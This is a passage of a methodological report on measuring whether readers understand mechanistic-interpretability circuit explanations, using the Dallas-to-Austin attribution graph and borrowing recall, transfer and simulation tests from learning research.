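# How to measure whether readers understand an explanation of a model's mechanism

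## What a circuit explanation says and what understanding it means

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers are set by training rather than by a programmer, so nobody can learn its method by reading the source code. Researchers look for the parts of the network that matter to one behaviour, work out how those parts affect each other, and then have to explain the result, which they may do with a diagram, prose, or both.

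Whether other people understand the explanation is a separate question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG*, a paper on describing circuit diagrams automatically, that a researcher who has found and verified a mechanism still has much work to do before humans can read it. Testing whether that work has succeeded requires asking readers to repeat the explanation, apply it, or make predictions from it. The choice of task largely determines what the test can detect.

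### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

The networks in question are language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce new tokens one at a time. They do this through many layers of computation. Each layer produces activations, numbers that represent how strongly its units respond to the current text. A single unit, or neuron, is a poor basis for an explanation because a typical neuron takes part in many seemingly unrelated functions. Researchers therefore prefer to work with features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network that responds to a recognisable property of the input or output. For example, one feature may respond to words for "capital city" in several languages, while another makes the model more likely to produce a particular next word.

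A circuit is the part of a network's computation that accounts for a given behaviour, described as components and their effects on one another. An attribution graph is a diagram of a circuit for one prompt, with features as nodes and estimated causal influence as weighted edges.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the recipe for making one. They first train a set of features to imitate one part of the original network (the layers that process each token position on its own), under a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. Swapping the imitation in produces a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but only approximates it. For a single prompt they then add correction terms, so that the replacement gives exactly the original's output, and they freeze attention, the machinery that moves information between token positions,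 at the values it had on that prompt. After that the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The incoming edges add up to the target's total input. In an invented example, a source feature active at 4, with a connection of 0.5, contributes 2. If the only other source contributes −0.5, the target receives 1.5 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

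The full graphs are too big to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues prune about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a figure of around two hours for an experienced person to read one graph by hand. So researchers usually also merge features that play a similar role into groups called supernodes, and the diagrams in published papers mostly show these groups.

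An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it with interventions, in which they switch off, strengthen or replace a component of the original model and see what changes downstream.

### The Dallas circuit

The rest of this report uses one small, well-studied example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. The researchers found evidence of two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut.

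Their simplified graph has six groups of features and one output. Three groups correspond to words in the prompt: *Dallas*, *state* and *capital*. A *Texas* group contains features for various Texas-related contexts, none tied to a particular city. The remaining two groups, *say a capital* and *say Austin*, contain features that push the model towards certain words. These labels involve judgement. One feature in the *say Austin* group responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it there because its relevant effect on this prompt is to strongly promote the word "Austin".

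An idea unit is one separately scorable statement in an explanation, such as "A activates B". Going by the list of paths in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Dallas circuit comes to nine:

1. The *Dallas* group activates the *Texas* group.
2. The *state* group contributes something to activating the *Texas* group.
3. The *capital* group activates the *say a capital* group.
4. The *Texas* group activates the *say Austin* group.
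5. The *say a capital* group activates the *say Austin* group.
6. The *say Austin* group makes the output "Austin" more likely.
7. The *Texas* group also makes the output "Austin" more likely directly.
8. The *say a capital* group also makes the output "Austin" more likely directly.
9. The *Dallas* group activates the *say Austin* group directly, without going through *Texas*.

Readers can easily get the shortcut in unit 9 slightly wrong. It ends at the *say Austin* group, and the simplified graph has no edge from *Dallas* to the output word. A reader who writes "Dallas leads straight to the answer" understands the general idea, and the scorer needs to decide before the test whether to give that answer the mark.

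We left "The model reasons in two steps" off the list because it follows from the units taken together and works better as a question than as a statement. If the explanation stated it, a reader could answer correctly by copying.

The list is also specific to one model and one set of analysts. Arora and colleagues note that studies of several models have found very similar circuitry for this kind of question, in which the model recalls the state and then its capital. But the groups differ. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Birardi and Paulo's automatic method produces eight groups, including a *say Texas* group with no counterpart in the nine units above. That model also gives "Austin" a probability of only about 30%, compared with 98% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A test about "the Dallas circuit" must therefore first specify the model and the list of units, because otherwise two scorers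 can mark the same answer differently and both be right.

### The same circuit in three formats

Format means the form in which someone presents a circuit: as a graph, as a narrative (connected prose), or as a combination of both. Here are the nine units as a narrative:

> The *Dallas* features, and to a lesser extent the *state* features, activate a group of features for Texas. The *capital* features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the *Texas* group each promote "Austin" both directly and by activating a *say Austin* group. The *Dallas* features also activate the *say Austin* group without going through the *Texas* group.

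The same content can be drawn as a graph with seven boxes and nine arrows. *Capital*, *state* and *Dallas* are in a row at the bottom, above the words of the prompt. *Say a capital* is above *capital*, and *Texas* is above *state* and *Dallas*. *Say Austin* is higher up in the middle, and the output "Austin" is at the top. One arrow goes from *capital* to *say a capital*, and *state* and *Dallas* each have an arrow to *Texas*. *Say a capital* and *Texas* each have one arrow to *say Austin* and another directly to the output. The last two arrows go from *say Austin* to the output and from *Dallas* around the side of *Texas* to *say Austin*.

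The combined format puts the narrative next to the graph, ideally with matching numbers on the sentences and arrows so that the reader can go back and forth between them. It presents each idea unit twice, so there is more to read, but it adds no new ones.

Even with identical content, the formats make different things easy to notice. In prose, a writer has to describe one branch before the other, and needs a word like "meanwhile" to keep readers from taking that order for a sequence of events. The graph avoids this problem, and readers can quickly see its shortcut as a line that bypasses *Texas*. But they may also look for meaning in where the boxes are placed. Lindsey and colleagues warn in a note on one of their diagrams that they chose the positions for convenience and that these need not match the order of tokens or layers.

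### Faithful, sufficient, understood

When people ask whether an explanation is good, they often conflate three questions: whether it is faithful, whether it contains enough information, and whether the reader understands it. An explanation can meet any two of these criteria and fail the third.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of who reads it. Suppose someone explained the Dallas prompt by saying that the model had simply memorised the sentence. Any reader could understand that explanation and correctly predict "Austin", but it would be mostly wrong about Claude 3.5 Haiku because it leaves out the Texas step. Matching outputs are not enough to show that a replacement model is faithful either, since it may reproduce every output on a prompt but compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how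 far the replacement and original models also respond alike when perturbed. The Dallas circuit does fairly well on this measure, as interventions on the original model confirmed the graph's main effects. But it is a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they say that their published examples are the successes.

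Sufficiency is how much of the computation the explanation covers. For example, the graph fully supports the sentence "Dallas activates Texas, and Texas leads to Austin", and a reader can understand it immediately. But the sentence omits the *capital* features, so no reader could learn from it what they are for.

Birardi and Paulo measure coverage for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, where the attribution graph contains 1,182 features. A human-made summary of that graph keeps 21 of them, in five groups. Its "completeness" score is 0.70, which means that 70% of the edges feeding into the summary's nodes, weighted by their influence on the output, come from features inside the groups. Its "replacement" score is 0.30, which means that 30% of the prompt's influence on the output passes through the grouped features. A reader could understand this summary perfectly and have no account of the other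 70% of that influence. Neither score measures what a particular reader needs, though, and the summary may still be useful. When Birardi and Paulo amplified features from its groups while suppressing another state's features, the answer changed to "Austin" for 38 of 49 other states.

Comprehension is what a reader can recall, infer or predict because of the explanation. The full pruned graph is more complete than any summary, but it fails on comprehension because hardly anybody could take in its tens of thousands of edges.

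A comprehension test should mark answers against the explanation rather than the model's behavior. A reader may correctly work out what the nine units imply about an intervention, but the model may then do something else because of a mechanism that the graph missed. Marking that answer wrong would mix the reader's understanding with the researchers' success in describing the model, and a low score would not show which was at fault.

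### Wording, content and situation

Psychologists who study reading distinguish several depths of comprehension. Noordman and Vonk (2007) trace the distinction to Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk, who proposed in 1978 that readers represent a text at three levels. The surface representation contains the text's words and sentence structure. The textbase contains the ideas the text states and the inferences that connect them. The situation model represents what the text is about. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students*, summarizing Kintsch's later theory, explains that readers build this model by adding background knowledge to the textbase. According to *Training Inference Making Skills Using a Situation Model Approach Improves Reading Comprehension*, the situation model is a nonlinguistic representation of the state of affairs the text describes.

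For the Dallas narrative, a reader who has only the surface level might remember that the word "bypassing" came near the end, or, for a graph, that *Texas* was on the right. A reader with a good textbase can list the nine units in their own words. A reader with a situation model has something like a working copy of the circuit in mind, and can change one part and work out what would follow.

To predict what a mechanism will do, a reader needs a working copy of it. If someone switches off the *Texas* group, units 4 and 7 drop out, so "Austin" loses two sources of support. The shortcut in unit 9 still feeds *say Austin*, and the whole *capital* branch still favours the name of some capital. The explanation therefore implies that "Austin" becomes less likely and that a capital of some kind remains a natural answer. None of the nine units contains this conclusion, and a reader might recite all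 of them without reaching it. The list has no weights, so a reader who declines to guess how far the shortcut makes up for the loss has understood the list well.

Repair requires more understanding. If a model with this circuit began to answer "Houston", the person fixing it would have to reason backwards from the symptom. Houston is in Texas, so information about Texas is evidently getting through and the fault more likely lies in the *capital* branch, around units 3, 5 and 8. They would then need to choose a change that restores "Austin" here without spoiling the answers to other prompts, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Kintsch similarly distinguished ordinary comprehension from learning. *From comprehension to learning and back again* summarizes his view that learning from a text depends on deep comprehension beyond a basic situation model, and that it takes effort and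 often intention. Remembering the exact wording seems to be of little use for either job, and a reader who has the explanation in front of them does not even need to remember the units.

The explanation describes the inside of a network, but its labels are all about American geography, and most readers already know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital. A reader who understands only the geography will predict "Austin" for the original prompt, and "Sacramento" if Oakland replaces Dallas, without having read the explanation. Questions about the shortcut, or about what the *say a capital* group does, are much harder to answer from knowledge of geography alone.

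The situation model is the attractive thing to measure when comparing formats, because in principle it does not depend on how the reader received the information. *Cross-codal integration of bridging-event information in narrative understanding* reviews evidence that people build and update such models from silent films and audio dramas as well as from text. Those are stories about events, so expecting the same of a diagram of features and arrows is an extrapolation.

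### The measures

The available tests cover these levels to different degrees, and some involve no human reader. For example, Arora and colleagues score a written description of a group of features by having a language model use it to predict the group's behaviour, then correlating the predictions with the true values. In the table, "closed-book" means the reader cannot look at the explanation while answering, and "open-book" means they can.

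| Measure | What the reader sees | What the reader does | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention test | The explanation, then questions or a blank page, closed-book | Recalls or recognises what the explanation contained | Idea units that match the list, such as "*Dallas* activates *Texas*" |
| Transfer test | The explanation and a problem that it did not state, open-book or closed-book | Uses the circuit to solve the problem, such as finding the fault behind "Houston" | A solution that follows from the circuit, by a key written beforehand |
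| Forward simulation | The explanation and an input | Predicts the model's output | The output that the model gives |
| Counterfactual simulation | The explanation, an input with its original output, and a stated change to the input, such as Oakland for Dallas | Predicts the new output | The output that the model gives on the changed input |
| Intervention prediction | The explanation and a stated change inside the model, such as switching off the *Texas* group | Predicts the effect on other groups or on the output | The measured effect, or the effect that the explanation implies |
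| Ratings and reading time | The explanation and a rating scale, while a clock runs | Reads, then reports how clear or how tiring it was | No answer is correct; the result is a judgement or a duration |
| Stand-in reader | A language model receives the explanation in place of a person | Answers the same questions, or predicts how features behave | The same key as for people, or a high correlation with the true values |

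## Recall and transfer tests from research on learning

Educational psychologists were testing whether people understood explanations of mechanisms long before attribution graphs existed. They also tested whether words, pictures or both worked best. Richard Mayer, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his colleagues ran many of these experiments, using short lessons on topics such as how lightning forms or how a car's brakes work. Mayer and Moreno (2002), in *Aids to computer-based multimedia learning*, describe these lessons as step-by-step accounts of a system in which a change in one part causes a change in another. Circuit explanations also fit this description, so most of the method can be used to test them.

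### How a session runs

The lightning lesson is a 140-second animation with spoken narration. It explains that warm, moist air rises and condenses into a cloud, and the top of the cloud freezes. Water and ice fall back through the cloud, dragging air down with them, and the moving air builds up electrical charges. The negative charges sink to the bottom. A "leader" of negative charge then moves down and meets a positive leader coming up from the ground. Negative charges rush down the path, and positive charges rush up it and produce the flash. The brake lesson is also a narrated animation, but it lasts only 45 seconds.

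*Cognitive Constraints on Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, Heiser and Lonn, 2001) describes a typical session. Students first fill in a questionnaire, rating their knowledge of the weather from 1 to 5 and ticking statements such as "I know what a low pressure system is". The researchers exclude anyone who scores above 7 out of 11, since a person who already understands storms could do well without the lesson. Self-ratings are less accurate than a quiz would be, but they reveal less about the lesson's content. Each student then watches one randomly chosen version of the lesson alone in a cubicle, with no control over the pace.

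The tests are closed-book and on paper. For the retention test, students have 6 minutes to follow a single instruction, "Please write down an explanation of how lightning works". They then answer four transfer questions, each on its own sheet with a limit of 2.5 minutes. The experimenter collects each sheet before handing out the next, so students can't revise earlier answers. The retention test has to come first because the transfer questions contain hints. One mentions air temperature, for example, which could remind students of a step they had forgotten.

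### Scoring recall

To score the retention test, Mayer and his colleagues break the explanation into idea units and count how many appear in a student's answer. The 2001 list has eight:

1. Air rises.
2. Water condenses.
3. Water and crystals fall.
4. The falling material drags wind downward.
5. Negative charges fall to the bottom of the cloud.
6. The leaders meet.
7. Negative charges rush down.
8. Positive charges rush up.

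Each unit is worth one point, regardless of wording. A student who wrote that "the steam turns into droplets" would get the point for condensation.

Two people need to be able to apply the list and get the same result. In the 2001 experiments, a second rater scored a tenth of the retention tests, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. A high correlation doesn't prove that the scores match, because a rater who gave every student one point less than the first rater did would still have a perfect correlation. *Cognitive Principles of Multimedia Learning* (Moreno and Mayer, 1999) reports agreement more directly, with two raters agreeing on 98% of the retention scoring in a random fifth of the tests. The main scorer also did not know which version of the lesson each student had seen. This is harder to arrange with circuits, since a reader who writes about "the arrow on the left"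 reveals that they saw the graph.

The length of the list affects the score. Moreno and Mayer used almost the same narration as the 2001 experiments but divided it into 19 units, some of them details, for example that the leaders meet 165 feet above the ground and that the downward rush is not very bright. A student who remembered every causal step and none of the details would get full marks on the short list but only about 8 out of 19 on the long one. The nine units of the Dallas circuit are all links between components, so that list, like the short one, measures memory for the mechanism rather than for details.

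### Scoring transfer

The four transfer questions about lightning ask students to use the explanation in different ways. "What could you do to decrease the intensity of lightning?" is a redesign question. "Suppose you see clouds in the sky but no lightning, why not?" is a troubleshooting question, and a similar one about brakes would ask why a car doesn't slow down when the driver presses the pedal. "What does air temperature have to do with lightning?" asks about the role of one factor, and "What causes lightning?" asks for the underlying principle. None of the four directly asks students to predict the effect of a particular change, though the temperature question comes close.

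Students get a point for each acceptable answer. Moreno and Mayer list examples of answers that they accepted and rejected:

| Question | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing the intensity | Remove positive ions from the ground | Remove trees and tall objects |
| Clouds but no lightning | The top of the cloud may not be high enough to freeze | It was not a rain cloud |
| Role of air temperature | The air must be cooler than the ground | Warm air rises |
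| Cause of lightning | The difference in electrical charges within the cloud | A step-by-step description that does not identify a difference in charge or temperature as the cause |

"Warm air rises" is true and comes straight from the lesson, but it is rejected because it does not say what temperature has to do with lightning. The step-by-step description would do well on the retention test, but it gets no credit here because the student has only repeated the explanation. Rejecting the answer about removing trees is more doubtful. According to the narration, the positive leader travels up from objects such as trees and buildings, so a student could reasonably argue that removing them follows from the lesson. An answer key like this always involves judgement, and researchers should write it before they see any answers. Otherwise they may accept or reject a borderline answer because of who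 gave it.

The transfer test has no fixed maximum score, and a student who writes down more ideas has more chances to earn points. Moreno and Mayer converted points to percentages by dividing by 9, the highest score anyone in the study achieved. A transfer score of 38% therefore does not mean that the student solved 38% of the problems, and comparing it with a recall score of 61% does not show that transfer was harder.

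### An experiment on adding text

Mayer and colleagues used these tests in 2001 to find out whether it helps to also print the narration on the screen. This might help because students can use whichever form suits them. In the second of their four experiments, 109 students each watched the same narrated animation with either no text on the screen, a short summary of each sentence at the bottom, or the full transcript there.

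| Version | Students | Idea units recalled (out of 8) | Transfer solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 36 | 5.22 | 4.64 |
| Summary text | 37 | 4.51 | 2.78 |
| Full text | 36 | 3.92 | 2.75 |

The students with the full transcript did worse on both tests than those with no text, by 0.86 standard deviations for recall and 1.20 for transfer. Mayer and colleagues call this a redundancy effect and attribute it to limited visual attention, since students cannot read a caption and watch an animation at the same moment. Another possible explanation was that students given a summary wasted effort reconciling it with the full narration. The full transcript left nothing to reconcile, but students given it did no better than those given the summary, which helped rule out that explanation.

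This result may not apply to the combined format for a circuit, even though that format also presents everything twice. Mayer and colleagues limit their prediction to fast presentations whose pace the learner cannot control, whereas someone with a printed graph and a narrative beside it can read a sentence, find the arrow and go back. But they also cite research in which removing printed text improved learning, presumably because a diagram already contained the same information. That is closer to the case of a circuit, so it isn't safe to assume that the combined format works at least as well as the better of the graph and the narrative alone.

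### How much pictures help

Mayer's best-known finding is that students learn better from words and pictures together than from words alone. Mayer (2023), in *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, counts 13 comparisons of the two that he and his colleagues ran. The median effect size on transfer tests was 1.35, far above the 0.40 that Mayer uses as the threshold for educational importance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had both would score above roughly 91% of those who had only words.

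There are reasons to expect smaller effects with circuits. All 13 comparisons come from one research group, and some of its early estimates have shrunk as more tests were done. The clearest case is the redundancy effect, which Mayer and Moreno put at 1.24 in 2002, based on two tests. *6.3. Evidence for Omitting Redundant On-Screen Text*, part of the book *e-Learning and the Science of Instruction*, lists four comparisons with a median above 1. By 2023 Mayer had 12 tests, of which 8 favoured leaving out the text, and the median had fallen to 0.10. He notes that the effect can shrink or reverse when the lesson is slow, the learner controls the pace or the text is short. The later tests may have included more lessons of this kind, or the early estimates may simply have been too high; the medians alone don't show which. The estimate for adding pictures has also fallen, though much less, from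 1.90 in 2002, when it was based on three tests with lessons about pumps and brakes.

The pictures also differ, because an animation of a brake shows real parts moving in their positions in a car, whereas the boxes in an attribution graph have no physical position. Comparisons of words alone with words and graphics do not show how people would do with only the graphics. An earlier experiment by Mayer and Richard Anderson, which Moreno and Mayer summarise, had a more useful design for this purpose. Students learned about pumps or brakes from animation and narration together, from the two in succession, from the animation alone or from the narration alone, and another group had no lesson. Replacing the animation with a graph and the narration with prose would let the same groups cover all three circuit formats and show how much readers can answer without any explanation.

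A "combined" explanation can also take several forms. In their first experiment, Moreno and Mayer showed three groups of students an animation. One group had text printed next to the relevant part of the picture, one had the same text at the bottom of the screen, and one heard the words instead. (The paper reports 132 participants, but the three groups add up to 122.) Students recalled 61% of the idea units when they heard the words, 48% when the text was nearby and 41% when it was further away. Transfer scores followed the same order, at 38%, 23% and 16%. A combined circuit explanation that did badly with its narrative printed below the graph might therefore have done better with each sentence beside its arrow. Researchers who compare formats test only one layout of each, so they should limit their conclusions to those layouts.

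### When recall and transfer disagree

Recall is easier to score than transfer, but the two tests can give different results. In the experiment on adding text, students who saw the summary remembered 0.71 fewer idea units than the group without text, a difference that Mayer and colleagues report as not significant. But they also produced 1.86 fewer transfer solutions, a clear gap. Someone who had run only the recall test might have concluded that the summary did little harm.

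The last two of the 2001 experiments had similar results. In one, Mayer and colleagues inserted six video clips of about ten seconds each into the lesson. The clips were about lightning but not about how it forms. One, for example, showed a storm victim on the way to an ambulance. Students who saw the clips recalled 2.77 idea units, compared with 3.22 for those who did not, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Their transfer scores were significantly lower, at 3.41 against 4.43. In the other experiment, all the students saw the clips, either before or after the lesson. Recall was again similar, at 3.37 for those who saw the clips first and 3.81 for those who saw them afterward, but transfer was much lower for those who saw them first, at 2.94 against 4.38. Mayer and colleagues think the clips started students off with the wrong ideas about what the lesson was for, so they took in many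 of the steps without connecting them into a chain of causes.

The evidence that clips harm transfer more than recall is weaker than this pattern suggests. The groups had between 16 and 21 students, and recall scores differed in the same direction as transfer scores both times, so a larger experiment might have found a significant difference on both tests. The researchers would have had to compare the two effects directly, because a significant difference on only one test doesn't show that the effects differ.

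Another difficulty is that recall and transfer tests often cover different parts of the lesson. Moreno and Mayer tested whether better recall explained the higher transfer scores of students who heard the narration. After they adjusted statistically for recall, the advantage remained in their first experiment but disappeared in their second. They warn against reading much into this because they had not designed the retention test to cover the exact facts that the transfer questions required. With a short list of idea units, whoever writes each transfer question can easily note which units it depends on, and then check whether readers who failed had forgotten those units or had remembered them but couldn't use them.

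### Why written recall may favour prose

In a retention test like Mayer's, readers explain what they learned in words, and a scorer compares the explanation with a list of sentences. This can favor people who have just read a narrative, because they can reproduce some of its phrases. People who have just studied a graph must turn boxes and arrows into sentences under a time limit, and may leave out a link that they could have drawn at once. Scorers give credit regardless of wording, but that does not help readers who find it hard to put a picture into words at all.

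The lightning experiments cannot show how large this advantage is, because every student in them received the words in some form. The concern is based on how the test works, and it is strongest when one group sees only a graph and another reads only prose. If the prose readers recalled more, the researchers would not know whether those readers had understood the circuit better or had only practised the right kind of answer.

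Replacing the written answer with a picture would instead favor readers of the graph. Moreno and Mayer also gave their students a matching test, in which they had to find and label eight things, such as the updraft and the freezing level, in still frames from the animation. The equivalent for a circuit would be a copy of the graph with empty boxes to fill in, and only readers of the graph would have seen that picture before. A fairer test lets everyone write, draw or do both, and gives the same credit for an arrow as for the equivalent sentence.

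### Questions for the Dallas circuit

For the circuit that produces "Austin", the recall question could be: "Explain how the model arrives at its answer to this prompt. You may write, draw or do both." Each of the nine idea units is worth one mark. An arrow counts if it connects the right two components in the right direction. The scorers also need some rules for unclear answers:

- "*Texas* leads to 'Austin'" gets one mark, for the direct link in unit 7. To get the mark for unit 4 as well, the reader has to mention the *say Austin* group.
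- "*Dallas* leads straight to the answer" gets the mark for unit 9, because it captures the main point, which is that the shortcut avoids *Texas*.
- "Dallas is in Texas" gets no mark, because it is a fact about geography and says nothing about the model.
- Links that do not exist cost nothing, but the scorers count them separately. Without that count, a reader could draw arrows between all the boxes and get full marks.

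Each transfer question below is worth two marks, one for each point in the third column. Mayer's open-ended scoring suits questions about lightning, which people could weaken in many ways, but a circuit with nine links allows only a few good answers. The two-mark limit also stops readers from raising their scores by writing more.

| Kind | Question | Earns a mark | Earns nothing | Main units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
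| Troubleshooting | The model answers "Sacramento". What might have gone wrong in the circuit? | (a) The *Texas* group did not become active. (b) It became active but its links to *say Austin* and the output failed. | "The *capital* group failed." "The model thinks Dallas is in California." | 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| Redesign | How could you change the circuit so that *Dallas* helps to produce "Austin" only by way of *Texas*? | (a) Cut the link from *Dallas* to *say Austin*. (b) Switch off *say Austin*. | "Switch off *Dallas*." "Strengthen *Texas*." | 1, 6, 7, 9 |
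| Prediction | The *say a capital* group stops working. What happens to *say Austin* and to the output? | (a) *Say Austin* gets less input, though it still has two sources. (b) "Austin" becomes less likely. | "The model can no longer answer 'Austin'." | 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| Underlying principle | What gives "Austin" an advantage over "Houston" and "Sacramento" in this circuit? | (a) It has support from *Texas*, which "Sacramento" lacks. (b) It has support from *say a capital*, which "Houston" lacks. | "Austin is the capital of Texas." | 4, 5, 7, 8 |

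The second answer to the redesign question is to switch off *say Austin*, which blocks the shortcut but leaves the *Texas* group promoting "Austin" directly. This answer is easy to miss because it looks too drastic. If the key listed only cutting the link, a reader who found the second answer would lose a mark despite understanding the circuit better than the key's author. This is a good reason to have a few people who know the circuit well try the questions before anyone finalises the key.

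The same trial should include people who have not seen the explanation. Mayer could exclude students who knew about storms, but excluding everyone who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas would leave almost no readers. The question about the underlying principle is the easiest to answer from geography alone. If people who have not seen the explanation score well on it, the question needs rewriting.

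### A test that was too easy

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tests comprehension of an actual circuit-tracing tool. ELIA is a web application for people who are not specialists in interpretability. Its three pages present different analyses of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. One page shows which words in the prompt influenced the output, another shows what kinds of task the prompt resembles, and the third shows a circuit graph. A second AI model writes an explanation of each display, so the circuit page combines a graph with text. Software checks the claims in each explanation against the underlying data.

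Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour using all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Eidt and Feldhus grouped them by previous experience with language models. Experts averaged 1.00, intermediates 0.98 and novices 0.95. The correlation between experience and score, 0.30, was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the system "reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels".

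The scores are too high to support that conclusion. With nine questions in total, an average of 0.95 means about one wrong answer for every two novices. The experts answered every question correctly, so the test could not show whether they understood more than the novices beyond that small gap, a problem known as a ceiling effect. The gap would be small if ELIA had brought the novices up to the experts' level, but also if the questions were so easy that anyone could answer them. Users said in interviews that displays such as the main circuit graph overwhelmed them with information, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect comprehension unless the questions required little of what the graph contained.

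In Moreno and Mayer's matching test, students who heard the narration labelled 93% of the items correctly, and the two groups with printed text labelled 80% and 77%. The two printed-text groups did not differ significantly, although they had differed on recall and transfer. Moreno and Mayer suggest that the test may have been too easy to separate them. However, scores of around 80% left some room for improvement, whereas scores in the ELIA study left almost none. The position of the text may instead matter less for labelling a picture than for recall and transfer.

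The study also had no control group that answered the questions from the graphs alone or without having used ELIA. Every participant saw the AI-written explanations, so we can't tell how many correct answers came from the explanations, from the displays or from what computer science students already know. Some may also have come from the facilitator's help, since Eidt and Feldhus report that users often relied on this person for context.

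With only 18 participants, the lack of a clear correlation between experience and scores is weak evidence that experience made no difference. The correlation was 0.30, with experts tending to do better, and its rough 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have had no effect on the scores or a large one. Only three of the nine questions were about the circuit page, and Eidt and Feldhus do not report its results separately, so the averages could hide more trouble with circuits than with the other two analyses.

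To show that written explanations narrow the gap between novices and experts, researchers would need to measure the gap with and without the explanations. They could randomly assign people at each level of experience to see the circuit graph either alone or with the explanation, and give everyone the same questions without help from a facilitator. The questions would have to be hard enough that experts get some wrong. Mayer's lightning test was hard enough for the students who took it, since even the best group in the experiment on adding text recalled only about five of the eight idea units.

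## Predicting the model's output on new and edited inputs

Researchers have to write and defend an answer key for transfer questions. If readers predict the model's output instead, researchers can find the right answer by running the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed forward and counterfactual simulation. In the forward task, people predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the counterfactual task, people see an input and its output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output that the researcher names. This early version gives people the target output, so they don't have to predict it.

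For the Dallas circuit, a counterfactual question in this original sense might be how to edit the prompt so that the model answers "Sacramento". Readers could replace Dallas with Oakland, Fresno or San Diego, and the researchers would have to run the model on every edit they received. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead made the edits themselves and asked people to predict the results, because this is easier to do on a large scale. Later studies have mostly kept their version. A lucky guess is more likely with it, because someone choosing between two outputs is right half the time by chance, while few random edits to the Dallas prompt would produce "Sacramento".

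### Predictions before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They dropped two for low scores on a screening test and one for finishing implausibly fast. Ten students came back for a second test, which brought the totals to 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The students predicted the outputs of two kinds of neural network. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

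Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME lists a few influential words or facts and their weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The prototype method shows a similar known example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that flips the prediction. The composite explanation combines all four.

The forward test had four phases:

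1. Students studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
4. They put these away too and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test had only two rounds. In the first, students saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second, they answered the same questions but also saw an explanation of the original prediction.

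An explanation's score is the student's accuracy after seeing it minus their accuracy before. A student who gets 20 of 32 predictions right before and 24 right after gains 12.5 percentage points (from 62.5% to 75%). The forward test is closed-book, so the gain depends partly on memory, and some students told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. The counterfactual test is open-book and mostly avoids this problem.

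### Four controls

Many explanations reveal the model's output, a flaw in the original forward task that Hase and Bansal call trivial to exploit. LIME, for instance, displays the model's predicted probability, so a reader can copy the answer without understanding the explanation. This answer leakage is severe in the Dallas circuit, where one of the groups is called *say Austin*. Hase and Bansal prevented leakage by never asking students to predict an output that came with its own explanation. Three earlier studies had used the same items for explanation and prediction.

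They also measured a baseline without explanations. People can learn a lot about a model from examples alone, and the students' average accuracy before any explanation was already about 63% for the film reviews and 71% for the income records. Without the baseline, all of that accuracy would have seemed to come from the explanations.

The third control is for prior knowledge, because anyone who knows the right answer can easily predict a model that is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the items so that the model was correct on half of them, and a student who always predicted the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half the edits changed the model's prediction, so a student who always predicted no change would also score 50%.

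Students had to answer every question. An Anchor rule covers only some inputs, so if students could skip the rest, a very narrow explanation would get an excellent score on the few it covered.

*Do Models Explain Themselves? (2023)* does not force annotators to predict an answer to every question. It has them judge whether the explanation entails an answer, and leaves out the questions where it does not. In one example, the explanation is that a monkey would not outlive a human because humans live for about 80 years on average. Annotators disagreed about whether this shows how the model will answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did, since the model apparently compares lifespans, while others objected that the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Leaving out such questions makes sense for scoring how accurate an explanation is. A comparison of explanation formats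 can be stricter, because every group receives the same circuit. The researchers can decide beforehand which questions can be answered from the circuit, use only those, and require everyone to answer them.

### What the explanations added

Hase and Bansal grouped the same predictions in two ways, by type of data and by type of test. The changes below are in percentage points. The ratings, from 1 to 7, are students' answers to "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

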